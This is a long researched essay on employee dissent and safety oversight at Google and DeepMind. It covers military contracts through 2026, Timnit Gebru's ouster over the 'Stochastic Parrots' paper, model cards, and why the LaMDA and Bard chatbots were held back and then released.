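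In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to deny military users access to the lab's technology and to set up a new body to prevent future military use. According to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*, employees told Time months later that they had received no meaningful response. Google told Time that it followed its AI Principles and that its Israeli contract was not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

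On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from the Principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which gave global competition for AI leadership as the reason, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Human Rights Watch condemned the revision. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, former DeepMind researcher Turner (2026) found this impossible to reconcile with a revision that Hassabis himself had announced. Hassabis may have meant that Google would still weigh benefits against harms. But in 2018 Google had also listed things it would refuse to do whatever the benefits, and the revised Principles contain no such list.

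The pledge had lasted a little under seven years. The four thousand employees who signed had won a company policy, which executives wrote and could change without asking anyone. No customer, employee or regulator had a contractual right to object.

### The contract of April 2026

Military staff were using Google's AI well before the 2026 dispute. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified work. Quartz (2026) reported that managers had told DeepMind staff at a January meeting that more such agreements were coming.

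The Pentagon also wanted such models on its classified networks. Work on those networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In response, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording.

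On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) says the signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. They argued that Google would be unable to see or stop what the military did with its models on a classified network. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Google's proposed terms already included conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but these would not have solved the problem the signers raised.

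Google signed that day, and told Business Insider that the deal was an amendment to an existing contract. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement lists domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight as things the models "should not be used for". Lawyers and policy researchers interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this wording placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use. He thought OpenAI had obtained at least some contractual protection against domestic surveillance, but the comparison is uncertain because OpenAI had published only part of its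 contract.

Pichai did not reconsider. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan said the open letter grew to around a thousand signatures. In a memo to staff, Google said that it "proudly" worked with the military. The researcher said that in the memo Google never explicitly acknowledged the new agreement, and that many colleagues did not know about it. Google did not answer Fortune's request for comment. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leadership.

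### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had been trying to prevent the deal since February. After Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed Alex Pretti in January 2026, Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department, and he first set out to end those sales. He widened his campaign when the Pentagon began to press AI companies for unrestricted use of their models.

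This account of the campaign comes from Turner. He gives dates, names and numbers that Google could contradict, and the New York Times reported on one of his petitions at the time. But neither Dean nor Hassabis appears to have publicly described their dealings with him.

Turner thought Google had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and strikes, and he doubted that Pichai would mind losing a hundred research engineers. But AI projects depend heavily on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he reckoned that ten of them might achieve what the hundred could not. He then decided that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, Google's chief scientist, had been about its thirtieth employee and helped to lead the Gemini project. In 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner believed that Dean would have to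 resign to keep this pledge if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, and that Pichai could not do without him.

He also saw a practical advantage in relying on one person. If several senior researchers agreed to resign together, Google could offer a few of them enormous bonuses to stay. The rest would no longer know who was still committed and might decide that leaving was pointless.

When Turner first wrote to Dean, in February, Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. Dean agreed to have lunch in March. In the meantime, Turner posted a message in an internal DeepMind channel calling for support for Anthropic, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He approached them privately about a petition asking Dean to act, which about 250 people signed within a day or two. Turner also got several senior employees to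 signal that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai.

On 9 March, with some encouragement from Turner, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner recruited eight of the eighteen signers from DeepMind. The New York Times later reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about the company. These officials remembered that Google had abandoned Maven and feared it would back out again. This is the clearest sign that the campaign had any effect outside Google, and it also shows that the 2018 protest still made some at the Pentagon trust Google less eight years later.

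Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page counterproposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It would have allowed uses such as missile defence while ruling out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could only advise, though it could delay a contract by up to ten days. If executives overruled the body, they would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees, and they could not close the body without notice. Turner wanted to prevent anyone from removing the new limits as quietly as Google had dropped the old ones. By his account, experts in military and surveillance law thought well of the plan.

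At lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. Two weeks later he sent the plan directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. They never gave him an assessment and passed him to more junior staff, who liked the plan but said an answer would take months. Other senior managers kept telling him not to worry, because the leadership would never sign a deal for "all lawful use". He learned from a group chat at 11:45 at night that it had signed one. He left Google on 9 June without another job.

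Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have put at least one binding limit in the contract. That inference is weak, because Dean could have made the threat and failed. Pichai may have feared the Pentagon more than losing his chief scientist. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so a successful threat would have had to persuade Google to walk away from the contract and risk the treatment Anthropic had received.

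Dean left in August 2026 to found a start-up with three senior colleagues. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* does not link his departure to the contract, and no public evidence does. Turner acknowledged this, but welcomed that Dean was no longer at odds with his pledge. The departure suggests that Dean had an attractive alternative to Google, so he could probably have made a believable threat to leave that spring. Nobody outside a small circle knows whether he made one.

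Turner concluded that a place in the company's decision-making is worth very little if it cannot produce one binding clause in a case this clear. Hassabis's defenders could reply that he may have prevented something worse, or that insiders still win in less public cases. Turner himself mentions that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. But such a review can only catch a project whose purpose Google knows in advance, and reviewers have much less to examine in an agreement that permits any lawful use.

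### Why Google gave way once

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that she thinks layoffs have weakened technology workers, and that they were never well organised because employers used to treat them so well. The drop in support for the protest letters fits her view. Alphabet had about 80,000 employees when the 2018 letter circulated and more than 180,000 by 2026, and the share who signed fell from around one in twenty to well under one in a hundred. But layoffs explain little about the people Turner was counting on, because leading AI researchers had excellent prospects elsewhere in 2026, and several of Google's had just left for competing labs.

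Google also made it harder to organise. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This probably kept the open letter smaller, since some employees had not heard of the contract. Protest was still possible, because Turner quickly found 250 signers through an ordinary discussion channel. Secrecy about the timing may have mattered more. In 2018 employees had nearly a year to argue about a contract that was already running, and Google could satisfy them by letting it expire. In 2026 they sent their letter on the day Google signed the contract.

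Rivals' deals partly shielded Google from criticism. By early May OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. But Google had military competitors in 2018 as well. Amazon was a contender for Maven, and the academics who criticised Google complained of similar contracts at Amazon and Microsoft. The difference may be that Google attracted most of the anger in 2018, while OpenAI had already drawn much of it in 2026. OpenAI's deal led to dissent among its staff and boycotts by its customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. So embarrassment could still influence an AI company in 2026, even on military work. Google signed about two months later, when such a deal was no longer very newsworthy.

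The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the most obvious change since 2018. When Google gave up Maven, it lost a customer's goodwill and some future sales. A company that refused in 2026 could expect the government to target its other business too, by telling military contractors to avoid its products. A judge later called the Pentagon's action against Anthropic illegal retaliation, but a company can lose many customers while it waits for a ruling. Google had more government contracts to protect than Anthropic did and was defending itself against monopoly cases. But it was also far richer, and Anthropic had shown that refusal was possible.

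AI had also become far more important to Google's business. By 2026 Google was competing with Amazon and Microsoft for government cloud and AI work, and trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in the models themselves. Turning down the Pentagon would have weakened Google's position in its main business, even though the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the leading AI labs were worth only up to $200 million each, less than Google's sales team had once hoped to earn from Maven each year.

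Google was already ignoring or punishing protest in 2024, and it dropped its pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so government pressure cannot explain why Google wanted to return to military work. Commercial competition seems the more likely reason, and the threat to Anthropic then made it harder to change course. The employees' weaker position made Pichai's decision easier, but even 4,000 signatures probably would not have reversed it.

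Some of those who objected have since given up on persuasion. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned over the Pentagon contracts. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) quotes him calling his decision "unavoidable". TechSpot reports that he thought there were still very good people at Google, but that they had less and less influence on its direction. Liguori stayed until October 2026 to organise her colleagues. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that she came to think petitions were not enough and that DeepMind's employees should have gone on strike. She had stopped work on her own the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and vacation time.

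## Google's Ethical AI team and its outside advisory council

Some Google employees had the job of criticising its technology. In late 2017, Margaret Mitchell, who had joined from Microsoft the year before, formed a small team in Google's research division to study the harms AI might do. Timnit Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. Gebru was known for showing, with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, that commercial software for guessing gender from photographs was nearly perfect on white men but very inaccurate on Black women. While interviewing at Google, she had signed the outside researchers' letter against Project Maven.

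*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the most detailed history of the team. It quotes Gebru and Mitchell at length, but Google's side comes mostly from statements, emails and unnamed employees. Simonite describes a team of about a dozen people with little formal power. Its main job was research, and Google did not regularly assign engineers to act on its advice, so Mitchell sometimes coded safeguards herself.

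Even so, the team changed some products. Its members noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails, tended to use male pronouns for engineers. One of them spoke quietly with an engineer on the project, and after further conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers. Google was giving up possible revenue, since Microsoft and Amazon had for years sold such services for almost any purpose.

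### Model cards

The team's most lasting achievement was the model card, a template for documenting a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a model should publish one or two pages about it. A hospital or police force choosing a model had no standard way to find out where it worked badly, and researchers had often discovered a model's biases only after people were using it.

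A model card has nine sections, covering the model's basic details, intended uses, factors that may affect its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on uses should also warn against unsuitable ones. The results section is the most demanding. Developers should report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one of them.

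The proposal required little that would hurt a company. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and that developers who could not fully describe their training data could give minimal information. A company can also publish a card with poor results and release the model anyway. Mitchell's team chose the name because it sounded neutral, and promoted the cards inside Google almost as a product because the company valued launches. Google's cloud division adopted the cards to show the public how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images.

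Other companies followed, including OpenAI, which published a model card for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) says such cards are especially common among larger corporations, and matches their contents to requirements in the EU's planned AI law. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards. It lists online tools for writing them and a Code.org lesson about them, and it found that having a card moderately increased a model's downloads, which gives developers a self-interested reason to write one. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) includes a model card among its components and says the card should cover risks and mitigations.

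The field might have developed something like model cards without Google's team. Mitchell and colleagues cited several earlier proposals for documenting datasets, including one Gebru had worked on at Microsoft. But their format for documenting models was the one that spread, and early adoption by a company of Google's size presumably helped. Model cards are one of the clearer examples of safety staff starting a norm that other companies took up, and the practice lasted after both of the team's leaders had lost their jobs.

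It is less certain how much the cards protect anyone. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people harmed.

### A council that never met

In 2019 Google also tried to get outside advice. On 26 March, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced a panel of eight to consider hard cases under the AI Principles that Google had adopted after Maven. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings that year, followed by a public report. It had chosen the members itself, and the announcement did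 not commit it to taking their advice.

Within a week, according to Time, one person had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another. The petition was against James, whose critics objected to her record on transgender rights. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reports that other members came under pressure to justify staying. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting. The company said it was "going back to the drawing board" and would find other ways to get outside opinions.

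The petitioners had wanted James off the council, but Google closed the whole council and does not appear to have appointed another. Employees could make an oversight body too embarrassing to keep, but they had no say in what came next. Google gave up very little, because the council could only advise. Closing it also spared Google from choosing between keeping James, which would have prolonged the anger among its staff, and removing only her, which would probably have angered conservatives.

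Google still had an internal panel, the Advanced Technology Review Council, which it later made responsible for reviewing DeepMind. In 2020 Gebru told Marian Croak, an engineering executive on the council, about a paper she was writing on language models. Croak said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy.

### What the paper argued

Google had a growing commercial interest in language models. In October 2019 it told reporters that BERT, a model trained on a huge collection of text, was improving its search engine. When a reporter asked whether BERT might learn sexist language, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, replied that the company looked for such problems and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. The Ethical AI team's work helped Google reassure outsiders, but the team had less of a role in planning. In September 2020, 40 employees met to discuss the future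 of language models, and nobody from the team was invited. Two other groups working on responsible AI attended, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics.

That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they assembled a group of seven authors, five of them at Google. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reported no new experiments and drew on existing research to question whether language models should keep getting larger.

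"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy used to train language models. It cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. It also argued that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit least from these models, because companies were not building comparable ones in many of their languages.

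They also argued that nobody can properly check a dataset that is too large to document, and that a very large collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI had gathered the training data for GPT-2, an earlier model, by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can distort the data further. The developers of one dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography but also some writing by gay and transgender people.

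Bender and colleagues thought the success of these models was misleading researchers too. A model could do well on tests of language understanding by exploiting patterns in the wording, without access to its meaning. Work on such tests also took effort away from other approaches. Ordinary readers might also trust fluent text because they assume somebody meant it. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together according to probability, with no reference to meaning.

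"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended setting a budget for documentation in advance and collecting only as much data as that budget could cover. Developers write a model card for a model they have already decided to build, but this rule would have prevented them from building many of the largest models. Few early readers saw the paper as a threat. Mitchell expected people to find it boring, and an academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

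### The order to withdraw it

Gebru told Dean about the paper in October, and he replied that the topic was not his area but that he would learn from reading it. She also told Google's communications department. The paper passed an internal review, and the group submitted it to a conference.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru to a video meeting and told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then sent a list of the paper's faults to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. According to Gebru's notes, the list included a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. It included no specific edits. Gebru sent back six pages of questions and explanation,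 and Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had complied.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. The second, reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, went to an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies. After two years of trying to change Google from within, Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results. She also told them to consider "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside".

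Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not meet the conditions. She said Gebru's employment would end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru says Google fired her, and Google maintains she resigned. She had said she would leave, but only if Google refused her terms, and at a later date. Google chose the earlier date and gave a disciplinary reason, so "fired" seems the more natural description.

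Gebru's offer to leave was the strongest kind of leverage an employee has, but she made it alone. Kacholia could accept it because Google thought it could manage without Gebru.

Dean defended the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the group had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He added that the paper ignored newer research on making large models more efficient and less biased.

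MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) checked some of this against the draft, which had 128 references. The draft did mention efforts to shrink models and measure their biases, but argued that they were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

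Both sides may be right about the timing. Gebru wrote that she had warned the public relations and policy staff before starting the paper and had sent it to more than 30 researchers, but neither step was the formal review Dean meant. Even so, missing citations usually lead to a revision, and Gebru had asked for guidance on making one.

The paper appeared in March 2021 with an acknowledgement that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names. It lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google kept its name off the paper but made it famous, and Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, later named everyone involved.

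### What the protests achieved

Two days after Gebru's departure, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. By 15 December, over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The rest of her team wrote to Sundar Pichai asking for an apology and her reinstatement. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reports that they also wanted Kacholia out of their reporting line. David Baker, an engineering director, resigned in protest after 16 years at Google (AI News, 2021).

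Google did not reinstate Gebru. About two thirds as many employees had signed in her support as had signed against Maven, and the request was probably harder to grant. Google could let the Maven contract expire without blaming anyone, but reinstating Gebru would have meant publicly overruling Dean and Kacholia.

According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal, and she wrote a script to retrieve her notes on such incidents from her work email. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential business documents. A press release from her lawyers said she was fired after "raising concerns of race and gender equity". Both accounts could be partly true. Copying company files is a plausible reason to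 fire someone, but Google was also judging an employee who was collecting evidence against it.

Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review for papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The longer text in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) shows that the sensitive topics also included bias in Google's own services. It also gives the context of the phrase in Reuters' headline. A manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation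 systems, but added that they need not hide from the real challenges.

Three employees told the reporters Dave and Dastin that the policy had begun in June 2020. Google had therefore tightened its control over critical research months before it saw the paper on language models, and Gebru's case was not isolated. After she left, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers' changes to a different paper on language models played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's own technology.

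NDTV reports that in February 2021 Google promised to grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff, and that Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit. Google also put Croak in charge of all its responsible AI teams. These measures dealt with some of Gebru's complaints about the workplace, but on research Google moved away from what she had requested. Dean promised firmer guidance on research priorities, which a Google source said meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial subjects.

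The dispute did Google some harm. Bengio left for Apple, the fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and one academic turned down a $60,000 grant. In May 2021 Dean admitted to a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. The same month, Google announced a larger role for language models in its search engine and voice assistant.

### A dispute about management

Another reading is that these events had little to do with the research. Other Google researchers told Simonite that papers often met objections, which authors could usually work through. Gebru had clashed repeatedly with managers and colleagues over racism and sexism, and one researcher described her behaviour as "very far outside the norm". Google said its managers had been cautious about explaining their feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. Some employees suspected that rival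 responsible-AI teams with closer ties to the product groups felt her team was intruding on their turf. The paper's mildness supports this reading, since many researchers found nothing in it worth suppressing. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* said the most interesting part of the story was how unnecessary it all seemed.

Kacholia demanded the withdrawal before Gebru emailed her conditions or wrote to the mailing list, so neither email can have caused the demand. Gebru's reputation may have made managers less willing to negotiate, and the second email probably explains why Google removed her so quickly. But someone had already decided that Google's name should not appear on the paper, and nobody has established who or why. According to Simonite, product leaders were among those who objected, and an employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research came closer to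 search and advertising. Google's recent policy on sensitive topics is consistent with that account.

Even if Gebru's departure is read as a management dispute, it does little to support the theory that employees can influence a lab from inside. If the team's influence depended on its leaders staying on good terms with executives, they had to limit their objections, as the officials Thomson described did over Vietnam. Gebru refused. A more tactful researcher might have kept her job and got a softened version of the paper published, but Google would still have decided how critical its own researchers could be.

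Google also resisted when no core product was involved. In 2016 its managers held up the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while they debated whether to discuss discrimination in public. Mitchell had to sit through rounds of meetings with lawyers about her research on detecting smiles. Both papers eventually came out. The team could sometimes win even when Google stood to lose sales, as the limits on face recognition show, but Google had barely entered that market, whereas search was its main source of income.

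Mitchell tried to save the paper on language models by telling executives that publishing it would help Google argue that it could police itself. The argument was good, but the executives still chose to keep Google's name off the paper.

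## The chatbots Google and DeepMind held back before 2023

Google kept a chatbot from the public while it was arguing with its own researchers about the risks of language models. It described the first version in January 2020 but released no chatbot widely until March 2023, almost four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The delay is the best evidence from the period that caution inside a large AI company can hold back a product. Executives cited Google's safety and fairness rules when they refused to release the chatbot, and its two main developers left in frustration. But Google relaxed its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, so safety staff may have caused less of the delay than it first appears.

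### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began the chatbot as a side project. The first version, Meena, was a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation and described it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). In one chat about cows at Harvard, Meena joked that horses go to "Hayvard". The researchers asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation, since a bot can make sense by answering "I don't know" to everything. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best older chatbot they tested.

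These scores did not measure whether a reply was harmful or biased. Adiwardana and Luong announced the work in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020), where they wrote that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of the challenges with safety and bias. They said Google might share the model itself with researchers in the coming months, but it never did.

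Noam Shazeer then joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) found that a larger model held better conversations but was not much safer. So the team had crowd workers talk to LaMDA, sometimes trying to provoke it, while others marked the replies that broke a list of safety rules. LaMDA learned from these labels to score its own drafts. It produced several candidates for each reply, discarded any that scored too low on safety and ranked the rest by quality. It could also check facts with a search tool and rewrite its answer.

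The team based its safety rules on the AI Principles that Google had adopted after the Maven protest, so the Principles affected how engineers built LaMDA as well as whether Google released it. But LaMDA was unreliable. Known sources supported 73% of its replies that made claims about the outside world. When it played Mount Everest in a teaching exercise, about 30% of its responses contained facts that testers could not trace. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA remained far behind crowd workers on safety and on support for its claims, and described their work as a recipe for future products.

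### The requests to release them

The fullest account of the argument over release is a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with an earlier language model. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. His account deserves some weight because he spoke under his own name and Google had given a similar reason in 2020, long before it had to explain why it had fallen behind.

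De Freitas and Shazeer kept asking to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month, and open a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demo. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which it answered once as Pluto and once as a paper airplane.

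Pichai asked the two men to stay, but he would not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its chatbots to the public the following year. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

In this case, the employees who threatened to leave wanted to move faster. Shazeer was among the most valuable AI researchers at Google, and its willingness to lose him rather than promise a release suggests that its caution was real. But Google could only hold back its own product. It hired both men back in 2024. The same year, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging that one of Character's chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

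Google may have come close to releasing LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the plan after his claims began to cause controversy internally. Google fired him after he published conversations with the chatbot, and it says his concerns had no merit, so he is not a neutral witness. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has also claimed that Google nearly launched LaMDA before ChatGPT, as Ross Kelly of ITPro reported. If Lemoine is right, Google dropped the release because of an internal dispute, not because a reviewer had found a danger. Google did let outsiders try a few experimental uses of LaMDA that year through its AI Test Kitchen site.

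### What the reviewers did

By the end of 2022, LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews under the AI Principles, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Google's central review team carried out hundreds of ethics reviews that year. Its fairness specialists usually approved a launch if the developers followed their suggestions, so it was unusual for a system to be held back for years. But Google does not disclose the outcome of each LaMDA review, and no public document shows a reviewer blocking Meena or LaMDA. Nemade attributed the refusal to the company's leaders, who may have been following reviewers' advice or using the Principles to justify a decision they preferred anyway.

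The evidence that reviewers had influence is better for Imagen, Google's text-to-image system. The reviewers worried about fake photographs of real people, violent or pornographic images, and stereotypes. Google stopped the system from producing pictures of people, even in early internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed, especially because other companies' systems could make such pictures. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that an existing detector could recognise them. After that, Google allowed pictures of people as long as none had a realistic face.

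Google still did not release Imagen to the public. Its tests had found that the system favored people with lighter skin and matched jobs to Western gender stereotypes. The account comes from a document meant to show that the review process worked, so it probably leaves out cases that went badly. Even so, it describes a specific objection, a restriction that annoyed users, and a test done before Google relaxed that restriction. These details are stronger evidence of influence than the number of reviews LaMDA went through.

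### DeepMind's Gopher and Sparrow

DeepMind also described language models without releasing them. In December 2021 it published a long paper on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF to follow a list of rules and to support factual answers with evidence from a web search. People who tried to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded 8% of the time.

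Safety researchers played a large part in building Sparrow, which they saw as a way to study how to make chatbots safer. This gave them influence over research, but it doesn't show that they delayed a product. DeepMind had no consumer business waiting to sell a chatbot, and no public record describes its safety staff asking for a delay that managers would not have chosen anyway. In January 2023 Demis Hassabis told Time that DeepMind was considering a private test of Sparrow later that year, and said it was right to be cautious. DeepMind never released Sparrow as a product.

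### How Google launched Bard

ChatGPT looked like the first serious threat in decades to Google's $149 billion search business. Grant (2023) reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that Pichai declared a "code red" and brought Google's founders back to review its plans. Google planned to present more than 20 new products in 2023. It still sounded careful in public. Curry (2022) quoted James Manyika, a senior vice president, in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, warning in December 2022 of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

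That same month, Jen Gennai told her staff that they might have to compromise so that Google could release products faster, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried in Insurance Journal. Gennai led Responsible Innovation, the group that upheld the AI Principles. Google scored products on readiness in several categories, and they would still need 100% on child safety. But Gennai said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, where staff might otherwise have aimed for 99%.

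Kent Walker, by then Google's top lawyer, similarly told the Advanced Technology Review Council, the internal panel of senior executives, that releasing AI was the company's priority and that the council should fast-track projects. Gennai recalled him asking, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. The New York Times reviewed a recording of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff, and Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reproduces the Times report.

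Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Later that month an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong. Another employee found that Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash.

In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the launch because they thought Bard was not ready. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

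Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority.

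Google still seems to have kept some of its earlier caution when it launched Bard. Some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors, and a reporter's test published in Fortune (2023) found none of the disturbing behavior that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown a few weeks before. Microsoft had to limit the length of Bing's conversations after the chatbot produced hostile replies.

Whichever account of the document is right, the reviewers had little authority over the launch. Google's undated outline *The AI Principles Review Process* describes a final step in which reviewers decide whether to pursue an application. By Gennai's own account, Bard's reviewers did not make that decision, and the leaders who did included those responsible for the product. Two employees told Bloomberg that most ethics reviews of products were voluntary. Others said that managers had told safety and ethics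 staff not to obstruct the new AI tools or try to kill them.

### Why Google waited and then stopped waiting

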